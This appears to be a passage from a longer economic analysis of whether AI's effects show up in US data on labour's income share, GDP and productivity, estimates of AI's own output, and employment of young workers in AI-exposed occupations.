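Most of the decline in the US labour share happened before today's AI existed. The BLS labour share was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s (Scheid 2026). It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to about 56% by 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics article). About 8 of the 11 points lost since 2000 had therefore been lost eight years before ChatGPT appeared.

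Earlier machines could still have caused the decline in labour's share. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper equipment, especially computers. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and the paper estimated 1.25. If the elasticity is below one, as most other estimates find, cheaper machines alone would have raised labour's share. Automation could still have lowered the share by transferring whole tasks from people to machines, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

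Elsby and colleagues found little support for the idea that the US labour share fell because equipment became cheaper or because trade unions declined, although news reports often mention the unions. They considered offshoring a more likely cause. When a US manufacturer moves assembly abroad and keeps design and marketing at home, the labour-intensive part of its production is no longer counted in the US national accounts.

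Another explanation for the fall in the labour share is that customers moved to very large, profitable firms that pay out a small part of their income in wages. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) found that this shift occurred while the labour share in a typical firm changed little. That stability is evidence against widespread replacement of workers inside firms, though software may have helped the leading firms to grow.

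These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap. Software can make a firm large, a large firm can move work overseas, and its owners can take their pay as profit. The measurement corrections also overlap, because the published estimates for self-employment, disguised pay and intellectual property add up to more than the whole decline.

Employees' share of GDI fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). The rise in the profit share equals about two thirds of the fall in employees' share.

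Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, disputes that shareholders are the main winners. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68% and after-tax profits by 113%, but dividends and interest payments rose by only 52%. Companies kept most of the extra profit for investment. This is a fair point about the cash shareholders received, but retained profits still belong to them and usually raise the value of their shares. Long has a stronger argument that some of the income went elsewhere, since production taxes rose by 87% and rental income, including homeowners' notional rent, by 92%.

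The most recent fall in labour's share is harder to explain. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that it moved with the business cycle in a similar way to earlier declines. Phillips quotes JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, who found that the rate of return on corporate capital rose around the pandemic and has stayed high. Generative AI is unlikely to have started a change that began with the pandemic, because few firms used it before 2023.

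Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the decline largely predates AI. He attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Scheid attributes at least part of recent productivity growth to AI. Both could be right if AI's contribution is recent and still small.

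Tariffs can also lower the measured labour share, because the BLS counts them as part of output though neither workers nor owners receive them. If production taxes, which include tariffs, rise from 8% to 9% of output and workers and owners divide the rest as before, a labour share of 54% drops to 53.4%, although owners' share falls too. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, removes these taxes from the calculation. On that measure, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and early 2026.

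Prakken's data stop at the first quarter of 2026, and the BLS labour share has since fallen another percentage point, from 53.7% to 52.7%. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion and then $206 billion over the same two quarters, according to BEA. AI may have contributed, but two quarters are too few to tell. BLS also revised the first-quarter share down from 54.1%, a change nearly half as large as the later fall.

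### How an AI effect would appear

Prakken calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. Because agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, Prakken expects them to push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, so that capital's share rises as the price of agents falls. This reasoning is sound for work that agents can do by themselves. But in some growth models, very capable machines raise labour's share by making the remaining human tasks scarce, so a stable share would not show that AI had little effect.

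The bakery shows where an AI effect would appear in the accounts. Suppose an AI service that costs $20,000 a year replaces one of its six employees, a bookkeeper paid $60,000. The owners keep the $40,000 saved at first, but competition from other bakeries later forces them to pass it on to customers.

| | Before AI | Owners keep the saving | Customers get the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $960,000 |
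| Purchases, including the AI fee | $400,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Value added | $600,000 | $580,000 | $540,000 |
| Pay | $360,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Owners' income | $240,000 | $280,000 | $240,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 52% | 56% |

The owners' gain is temporary, while the AI company and its suppliers keep receiving the fee. An AI-driven rise in the capital share would therefore probably appear first in the profits of firms that adopt AI early, then increasingly in those of companies that supply models, chips and data centres. The national share also depends on whether the bookkeeper finds other work. If another firm hires the bookkeeper at similar pay for work that AI cannot do, much of the lost labour income comes back.

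If AI is reducing labour's share, the fall should be larger in industries where AI does more of the work. A similar fall in restaurants and software firms would suggest another cause, such as tariffs or weaker competition for workers. AI should also change the makeup of capital income. It should increase depreciation, because chips become obsolete within a few years, and income from software, but there is no obvious reason for it to increase homeowners' notional rent.

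Telling whether AI or monopoly is raising capital's share of income requires data on quantities as well as incomes. If computing gets cheaper, firms use far more of it, and its owners still receive a growing share of income, then machines are replacing people in the way Prakken describes. If profits rise while firms use about as much computing as before, they are probably charging higher prices or paying workers less.

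A very large shift would be easier to recognise. If about 9% of US income now goes to the owners of machines and about 50% to employees, roughly 20 percentage points would have to move from employees to owners before the two shares were equal. That is nearly twice the fall in labour's share since 2000 from all causes.

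## GDP, productivity and estimates of AI's own output

Income shares show who receives output, but not how fast it grows. If machines were taking over production, the economy should also produce more in total, or more per hour of human work. Both measures looked strong in the United States in late 2026. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, as businesses produced more while total hours stayed the same. That was the fastest rise since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

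A single quarter is weak evidence, and a month earlier the same agency had put the figure at 3.6%. Over the full year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of 2007–19 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the US economy had recovered from a slow decade, and would have no reason to suspect that a new kind of machine was involved.

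### The dispute over productivity in 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises the evidence. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%.

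Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "J-curve". When a very general technology arrives, firms first spend years buying equipment, retraining people and reorganising, which costs money and adds little to measured output. The gains come later, and Brynjolfsson thinks the United States has entered this "harvest phase".

Later data weakened the argument. The 3.7% was a running estimate published before the official figure, which was initially 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The current official figure is 0.2%, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that productivity rose 2.3% in 2025, after 3.2% in 2024. Growth in 2025 was good by recent standards, but a slowdown would be unusual at the start of a take-off.

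The Economist's sceptical *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* was also wrong to expect growth of about 1.9% for 2025, but its direct estimate of AI's contribution is more useful. The share of US working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and in studies of real workplaces AI makes people 15–30% more productive. An extra 1.6% of hours, each 15–30% more productive, adds about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considered even this too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. However, the figures for hours date from mid-2025, and people have probably used AI for more of their work since then.

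Productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If ten workers in a hundred produce $40 an hour and the rest produce $70, the average is $67. When the ten leave, the average rises to $70 even though no one produces more. Tighter immigration policy had this kind of effect in 2025 by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low.

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest where people use AI most. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) lists AI as a possible cause. But the sector had averaged 7.7% growth a year since 2010, so the latest figure is only about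 six percentage points above its average. The sector also employs just 1.8% of workers. And installing new chips in a data centre raises output per worker without making any worker more efficient.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared three groups of industries, sorted by how much of their work AI could affect. They found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. However, the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time, and a real AI effect should widen the gap between them.

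AI most likely adds a few tenths of a percentage point a year. That gain would be valuable, but it is smaller than the revisions to the data, so the aggregate figures can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Growth from building data centres

AI also raises GDP before it produces anything, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP. Private investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to early figures in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Spending on data centres and the computing and communications equipment in them is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP.

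Estimates of how much AI investment adds to GDP growth differ enormously, mostly because of imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. GDP covers only what the country itself produces, so it includes investment but subtracts imports, and the purchase adds nothing. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI-related investment added.

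Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, in an estimate that newspapers quoted widely but that did not subtract imports. For a newer estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, so the rest raised GDP by only about 0.3%, spread over more than two years. The effect rises to 0.6% when it includes extra spending by shareholders, whose shares gained value during the boom.

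Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). It is hard to reach an estimate that high after subtracting imports. Furman's main result comes from only one model, but the import data support it.

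Data-centre investment measures what people spend on machines, not what the machines produce. A data centre that will stand idle adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as one that will run at full capacity. Higher prices also account for part of the spending. Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for years.

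### What GDP can miss

AI might be changing the economy in ways that GDP doesn't record. This could happen for four main reasons, some more important than others.

Falling prices hold down a sector's weight in real GDP growth. That growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of every product, weighted by spending on each. If the quantity of AI services rises tenfold while their price falls by 90%, spending on them stays the same, and so does their weight. For decades, each generation of computer chips did vastly more than the last, yet chips remained a small part of GDP. A small weight can be correct, as it was for drafting at stage B of the translation office.

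AI is also mostly an input to other goods. If a bakery pays $20,000 a year for an AI service that becomes 16 times as good, while the fee and the bread stay the same, a statistician who adjusts for quality will record 16 times as much output at the AI company. The statistician must also record that the bakery used 16 times as much AI to make the same bread, so the bakery's real value added falls by as much as the AI company's rises. The choice of deflator therefore shifts real value added between the two firms without changing GDP. It changes GDP only for AI that households buy directly, that other countries buy, or that counts as investment. If better AI helps the bakery make more or cheaper bread, that gain enters GDP through the bread.

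GDP values things at their price, so it leaves out free services. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a tax form pays nothing, so consumer spending does not change. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues have proposed a supplementary measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). They ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month, and hold some of them to their answers so that the choice has real consequences. Counting Facebook this way would have raised annual US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Collis and Brynjolfsson used the same approach to estimate that generative AI is worth $97 billion a year to its American users.

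In these surveys, each person says how much they would have to be paid to give up a good, so the values of different goods can add up to more than total income. Most people would demand more than their entire income to give up running water, and more than their entire income again to give up electricity.

New goods are the hardest problem for a price index, because it compares the price of the same thing on two dates and a new good has no earlier price. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a few dollars' worth of antibiotics would now probably cure. A price index measures how much cheaper antibiotics have become since they went on sale, but it misses the benefit of their becoming available at all. Adding new goods late also distorts the index. The US consumer price index was slow to include mobile phones, and Jerry Hausman calculated that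 this overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

Philip Trammell argues that for this reason even full automation need not make measured GDP growth extremely fast. If machines did all the work and improved people's lives mainly by inventing things, while the quantity of each existing good grew by 3% a year, measured growth would be about 3%, however valuable the inventions were. He is right about how the indexes work, but his argument is less convincing as a forecast because GDP includes investment as well as consumption. An economy that doubled its robots and power stations every year would have very fast measured growth in goods that already exist.

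Some commentators claim that AI already produces a large amount of "dark output", meaning work that no statistic records. In a typical case, an employee uses $5 worth of AI to write a report for which a consultant would have charged $5,000. If the report is worth $5,000, then $4,995 of its value is missing from the national accounts.

The $5,000 price is doubtful, because the employee would probably never have paid it and may have asked for the report only because it was almost free. If the report does help the firm, the firm's sales rise or its costs fall, and GDP includes the gain. Pricing machine work at human wages also gives implausible results. A typical computer of the 1990s could out-calculate the world's population, so by this method one desktop machine would have had a "dark output" larger than the world economy. The claim does hold for free services that people use at home, which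 GDP-B tries to measure.

Economists have looked for missing output before. When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, several asked whether statistics had overlooked the benefits of the internet. Two well-known studies, one by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf and the other by Chad Syverson, concluded that the errors were real but far too small to explain the slowdown.

### The AI sector as an island

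Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, accept that conclusion and do not claim that AI distorts GDP much today. They worry about later, because chips and the internet helped people to work, while AI may replace them. Human time and attention limited how much could go unmeasured in the past, and that limit may disappear. They therefore propose tracking AI separately, with a measure they call AI GDP. (Korinek also works at an institute that belongs to Anthropic, though not in connection with this paper.)

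They imagine that all the AI data centres and research laboratories in the United States are on a single island. The island imports electricity and human labour, and exports answers, code and other AI services. As with any country, its GDP is the value of what it produces for final use or export minus the value of what it imports. Training a new model counts as investment, like a firm's spending on research.

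No agency collects accounts for such an island, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate them from electricity:

1. They start from estimates of how much power AI data centres use, and divide by what each type of chip consumes to get hours of chip time.
2. They multiply those hours by what it costs to rent such a chip for an hour. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025.
3. They assume that half of the computing trains models and supports research, and that the other half runs models for users.
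4. They multiply the users' half by 1.5 to estimate what customers pay, because AI companies charge more than the computing costs them.
5. They subtract electricity and the pay of the people who run the data centres and services.

| AI GDP of the United States, in $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
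| minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| minus human labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

AI GDP therefore grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. An independent estimate based on chip sales gives a similar amount of computing, after allowing for its global coverage.

The estimate of computing is the most reliable part of the method. Everything else is calculated from it in fixed proportions, so estimated AI GDP is always close to 1.14 times the rental value of the chips. If customers stopped finding AI useful but companies kept the chips running, the estimate would not fall. The even split between training and use is also a guess based on scattered reports. However, the method does include free chatbots, because their chips use power whether or not anyone pays.

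AI GDP is calculated without deducting the price of the chips, just as a bakery's value added is calculated with no deduction for wear on its ovens. AI chips last only a few years, so a large part of AI GDP only covers the cost of replacing them.

### How output can grow by 145% and by 2,658%

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that AI GDP, adjusted for price and quality, grew by 2,658% in 2025, to about 28 times its earlier level. Both growth rates can be correct because the first measures dollars and the second measures what those dollars bought.

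The adjustment relies mainly on a price index for AI services. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their scores on standard tests and record each group's lowest price per token every month. At a given score, the price falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But models also use more tokens, with answers to test questions becoming about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much AI work (35 divided by 2.2), so the price of a given amount of work falls by about 94% a year.

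Spending on running models grew 2.4-fold in 2025. If each dollar bought 16 times as much, the quantity bought grew about 39-fold. Training grew more slowly, by about ninefold, because the amount of computing tripled and better methods made each unit nearly three times as effective. Combining the two and subtracting the inputs, which grew much less, gives the 28-fold increase.

The 94% figure is right only if two models with the same test score are equally valuable and 16 times as many answers are worth 16 times as much. Neither is safe to assume. Sixteen drafts of an email are not worth 16 times as much as one. Many customers also buy the newest model whatever it costs, so they do not benefit when last year's quality gets cheaper. If the true price fell by 50% a year, the quantity of AI services would have multiplied by about five instead of 39. Korinek and McKelvey note that this growth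 would still be extraordinary.

The index may also miss gains because it adds a new top group of models only in the month after the group's release. When a model does something no earlier model could, the index shows no improvement, as with antibiotics.

The adjusted series exaggerates AI's output because it values the enormous quantity of 2025 at the high prices of 2023, when nobody would have bought anything like that much. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy produced. Taken literally, that would mean machines already out-produce people. Valuing stage B's drafting at stage A's prices exaggerated the translation office's growth in the same way.

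The estimated effect on national growth is just as sensitive to which year's weights are used. AI's growth of 2,658% adds about 9 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if it is weighted by AI's place in the 2024 economy, but less than 1 point with 2025 weights and prices. Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound of 4 points, which would apply if every improvement in AI carried straight through to final goods. Productivity figures have been mostly ordinary, which suggests that little of the improvement has reached those goods so far.

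They expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's model. The price might therefore stop falling, and growth in AI's output would show up in GDP. This change could be abrupt. In the office example, once the software can also do the checking, an extra hour of machine time adds 30 times as much output, even though the number of machine-hours has not changed.

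The price of computing is therefore worth tracking along with its quantity. If firms use far more computing and pay more per hour for it, AI is becoming more valuable as well as more abundant. The recent rise in computer prices is consistent with this, but prices would also rise if chip factories could not keep up with orders. GDP could be a late signal, and some researchers argue that AI could become dangerous before growth changes at all.

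### AI's output next to the whole economy

US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025 and was running at about $33 trillion a year in late 2026. Employees' pay was about $16 trillion in both years.

| | Dollars a year | Share of GDP | Compared with employees' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP, 2025 | $251 billion | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% |
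| Spending on data centres and their equipment, 2026 | $840 billion | 2.5% | 5% |

By this estimate, the value of AI's output in 2025 was about equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It made up less than a tenth of the income that the owners of all machines and software receive.

Revenue is the easiest of these numbers to observe, and it shows that somebody was willing to pay. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing in November. The Next Web reported the same month that OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before.

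But revenue is not value added, and both companies buy very large amounts of computing from other firms. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, so its costs were about twice its revenue. The national accounts would not count much of this as a loss, because they treat money spent on developing a model as investment. Revenue also leaves out free use and AI inside other businesses, such as the models that Google runs in its own search engine.

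Revenue can serve as a check on AI GDP. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $5 billion, or $20 billion at an annual rate. Korinek and McKelvey's method implies $164 billion of AI services that year. Some of the difference comes from free services and from other companies that run AI models, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and many smaller ones. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of AI GDP in 2025 was computing that companies supplied in the hope of earning money later.

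When would AI GDP pass half of US GDP? It would have to become about 62 times as large as in 2025, or more if the economy grows in the meantime. If US GDP rises by 5% a year in money terms and AI GDP by 145%, the calculation is short:

AI GDP in 2029 = $251 billion × 2.45^4 ≈ $9 trillion, or 24% of US GDP

AI GDP in 2030 = $251 billion × 2.45^5 ≈ $22 trillion, or 55% of US GDP

By this extrapolation, AI would pass half of GDP in 2030. A year later, AI GDP would be about $54 trillion, or 129% of total GDP, which is impossible, so the two can't both keep growing at the assumed rates. For total GDP to grow by 5% in 2030, the rest of the economy would have to shrink by nearly 40% that year. If the rest of the economy kept growing at 5% instead, AI would pass half of GDP in 2031, and total GDP would grow by about 55% that year. The extrapolation therefore assumes an economic transformation about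 as large as the one it seems to predict.

Reaching $22 trillion in 2030 would also require customers to buy about $14 trillion of services, nearly as much as US employers now pay all their employees. Customers would spend that much only if AI were doing work of comparable value. The growth of AI GDP up to 2025 cannot show that AI will do so, because that growth came largely from companies buying chips ahead of demand.

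Electricity would run short as well. The island's power bill doubled in 2025 to $11.9 billion, enough to buy about 140 billion kilowatt-hours at industrial prices. If AI's consumption doubled every year until 2030, it would roughly equal what the country generates today.

The date also comes much later if growth is slower. If AI GDP doubles every year, it passes half of US GDP in 2032. If it grows 60% a year, it passes that mark in 2035, and at 30% a year, which would still be remarkable for any industry, in 2045. Growth at AI companies can change sharply from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third.

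## Wages and employment in occupations exposed to AI

If AI were replacing translators but not plumbers, payrolls would probably show it well before GDP did. Economists therefore compare employment and pay between occupations where AI could do much of the work and occupations where it could do little. By mid-2026, the clearest change in US payroll data was weak hiring of people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to it.

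### How economists score exposure

An occupation's exposure to AI is an estimate of how much of its work AI could speed up. Many studies use scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks listed in a database of about 800 US occupations. A task scores 1 if a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least halve the time it takes. It scores 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores. If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, and five score 1, two score 0.5 and three score 0, the occupation's exposure is 0.6.

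This score doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. It also reflects the models of early 2023 and doesn't account for whether anyone uses AI for the task. Anthropic therefore built a second measure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to tasks that people hand over entirely and half weight to tasks they do together with Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

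Before ChatGPT appeared, workers in the most exposed quarter by this measure earned 47% more than those with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that changed the job market for well-paid, highly educated workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

### The ADP payroll study

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. It tracks a fixed set of firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by Eloundou's AI exposure scores, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

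| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

The study's main result, from the last two rows, is a 19% shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level, but it is at 89% (1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

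This measure overstates job losses if young people move between the groups. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a home health aide lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Total employment among 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, with few layoffs but reduced hiring.

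The best evidence that AI is involved comes from differences in how people use it. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in exposure to uses in which people hand tasks over to AI entirely. Exposure to uses in which people work with AI had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with a gain of about 2% among workers in their forties. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

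Pay hardly changed. Young people's starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Among workers who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. The records cover only base pay and omit bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change wages and may cut hiring first. Or AI may raise pay in some occupations, as software did for accounting clerks, and lower it in others, as happened to inventory clerks, leaving average pay little changed.

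### The monthly updates

The shortfall reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and took another 11 months to grow by four points. The gap is still widening, but no faster than before, even though AI systems improved greatly in the final months of that period.

Brynjolfsson's lab and ADP now publish monthly updates. In *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported that employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell 3% in the year to July 2026, the 34th consecutive month of contraction. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat.

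Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in October, breaks down employment by sex. Over the past year, young women's employment fell 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and 3.6% in the least exposed. Young men's employment fell 3.1% in the most exposed occupations and rose 1.1% in the least exposed. Something besides AI is evidently reducing young women's employment, because the least exposed occupations include physical work that language models can hardly do.

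### Other explanations for the gap

Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because US rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this using existing estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was still 18 percentage points after the adjustment. Exposed occupations are on the whole less sensitive to interest rates than others, since construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

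Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. The gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so a weaker market for graduates cannot fully explain it.

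The pandemic complicates the choice of starting point. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when their workers could work from home, and young people's relative employment in them rose by 13 points. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the boom, but the other 17 need a different explanation. According to the dashboard, however, the falls do not become statistically significant until 2024 under the study's fullest set of controls, and the earlier ones probably had other causes.

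ADP's clients are also not typical of the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 in the survey. In professional, information and financial services the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differed most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew much faster than unexposed ones in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the difference. The 19% shortfall therefore seems about right for white-collar industries but too large for the whole economy.

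### Studies that find little or no effect

Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare unemployment rates for the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and workers with no exposure. The gap hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. The method would detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it would easily detect a white-collar recession that doubled exposed workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%.

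The same data contain a weak sign of the hiring slowdown. The rate at which 22–25-year-olds started new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Young people who are not hired may stay in another job or return to college, in which case they do not count as unemployed.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and any harm from AI should be easiest to see. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This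 is good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment but weaker evidence against a modest decline, because the survey reaches few people in so narrow a group.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports several other results. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment, and a follow-up that allowed for underlying differences between occupations found none. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors, in data ending in 2024. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that junior hiring fell in exposed jobs, but they could explain the decline by remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the ADP payroll data, possibly because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead.

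The most direct challenge comes from a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They found the same divergence between younger and older workers, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were replacing young workers, firms that encouraged its use should have cut back more on them. In the United States, however, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. Neither result is decisive, because Danish employees can use AI without encouragement, and American firms that adopted it early may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

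Even if the payroll study is right, studies of total employment could detect no effect. Young people in the two most exposed groups made up about 4% of the ADP sample in 2022. Even if AI caused their entire 21-point divergence from other young workers, the loss would be less than 1% of the sample's jobs.

### How much people use AI at work

Many workers use generative AI, but most use it lightly. In one survey reported by The Economist, 41% of US workers had used it at work by November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier; the figure was 36% in another survey. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, and it was used in under 6% of working hours in mid-2025. Growth may have become uneven, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent surveys show workplace use falling.

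These surveys count only people's hours, so they miss AI agents that work unattended. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' hours outnumbered employees' by six to one at the company in August 2026. As with the drafting software in the translation office, this does not mean that agents did six times as much work. It is more telling that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention has become the scarce input, much as checking did at stage B. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Anthropic makes the AI and has rebuilt its work around it, so other firms may take much longer to reach this point.

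Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as "automation", in which people hand over a task with little further input, such as a translation, or "augmentation", in which they work on the task with Claude. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website and apps in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. By this count, people were not handing over more of their tasks.

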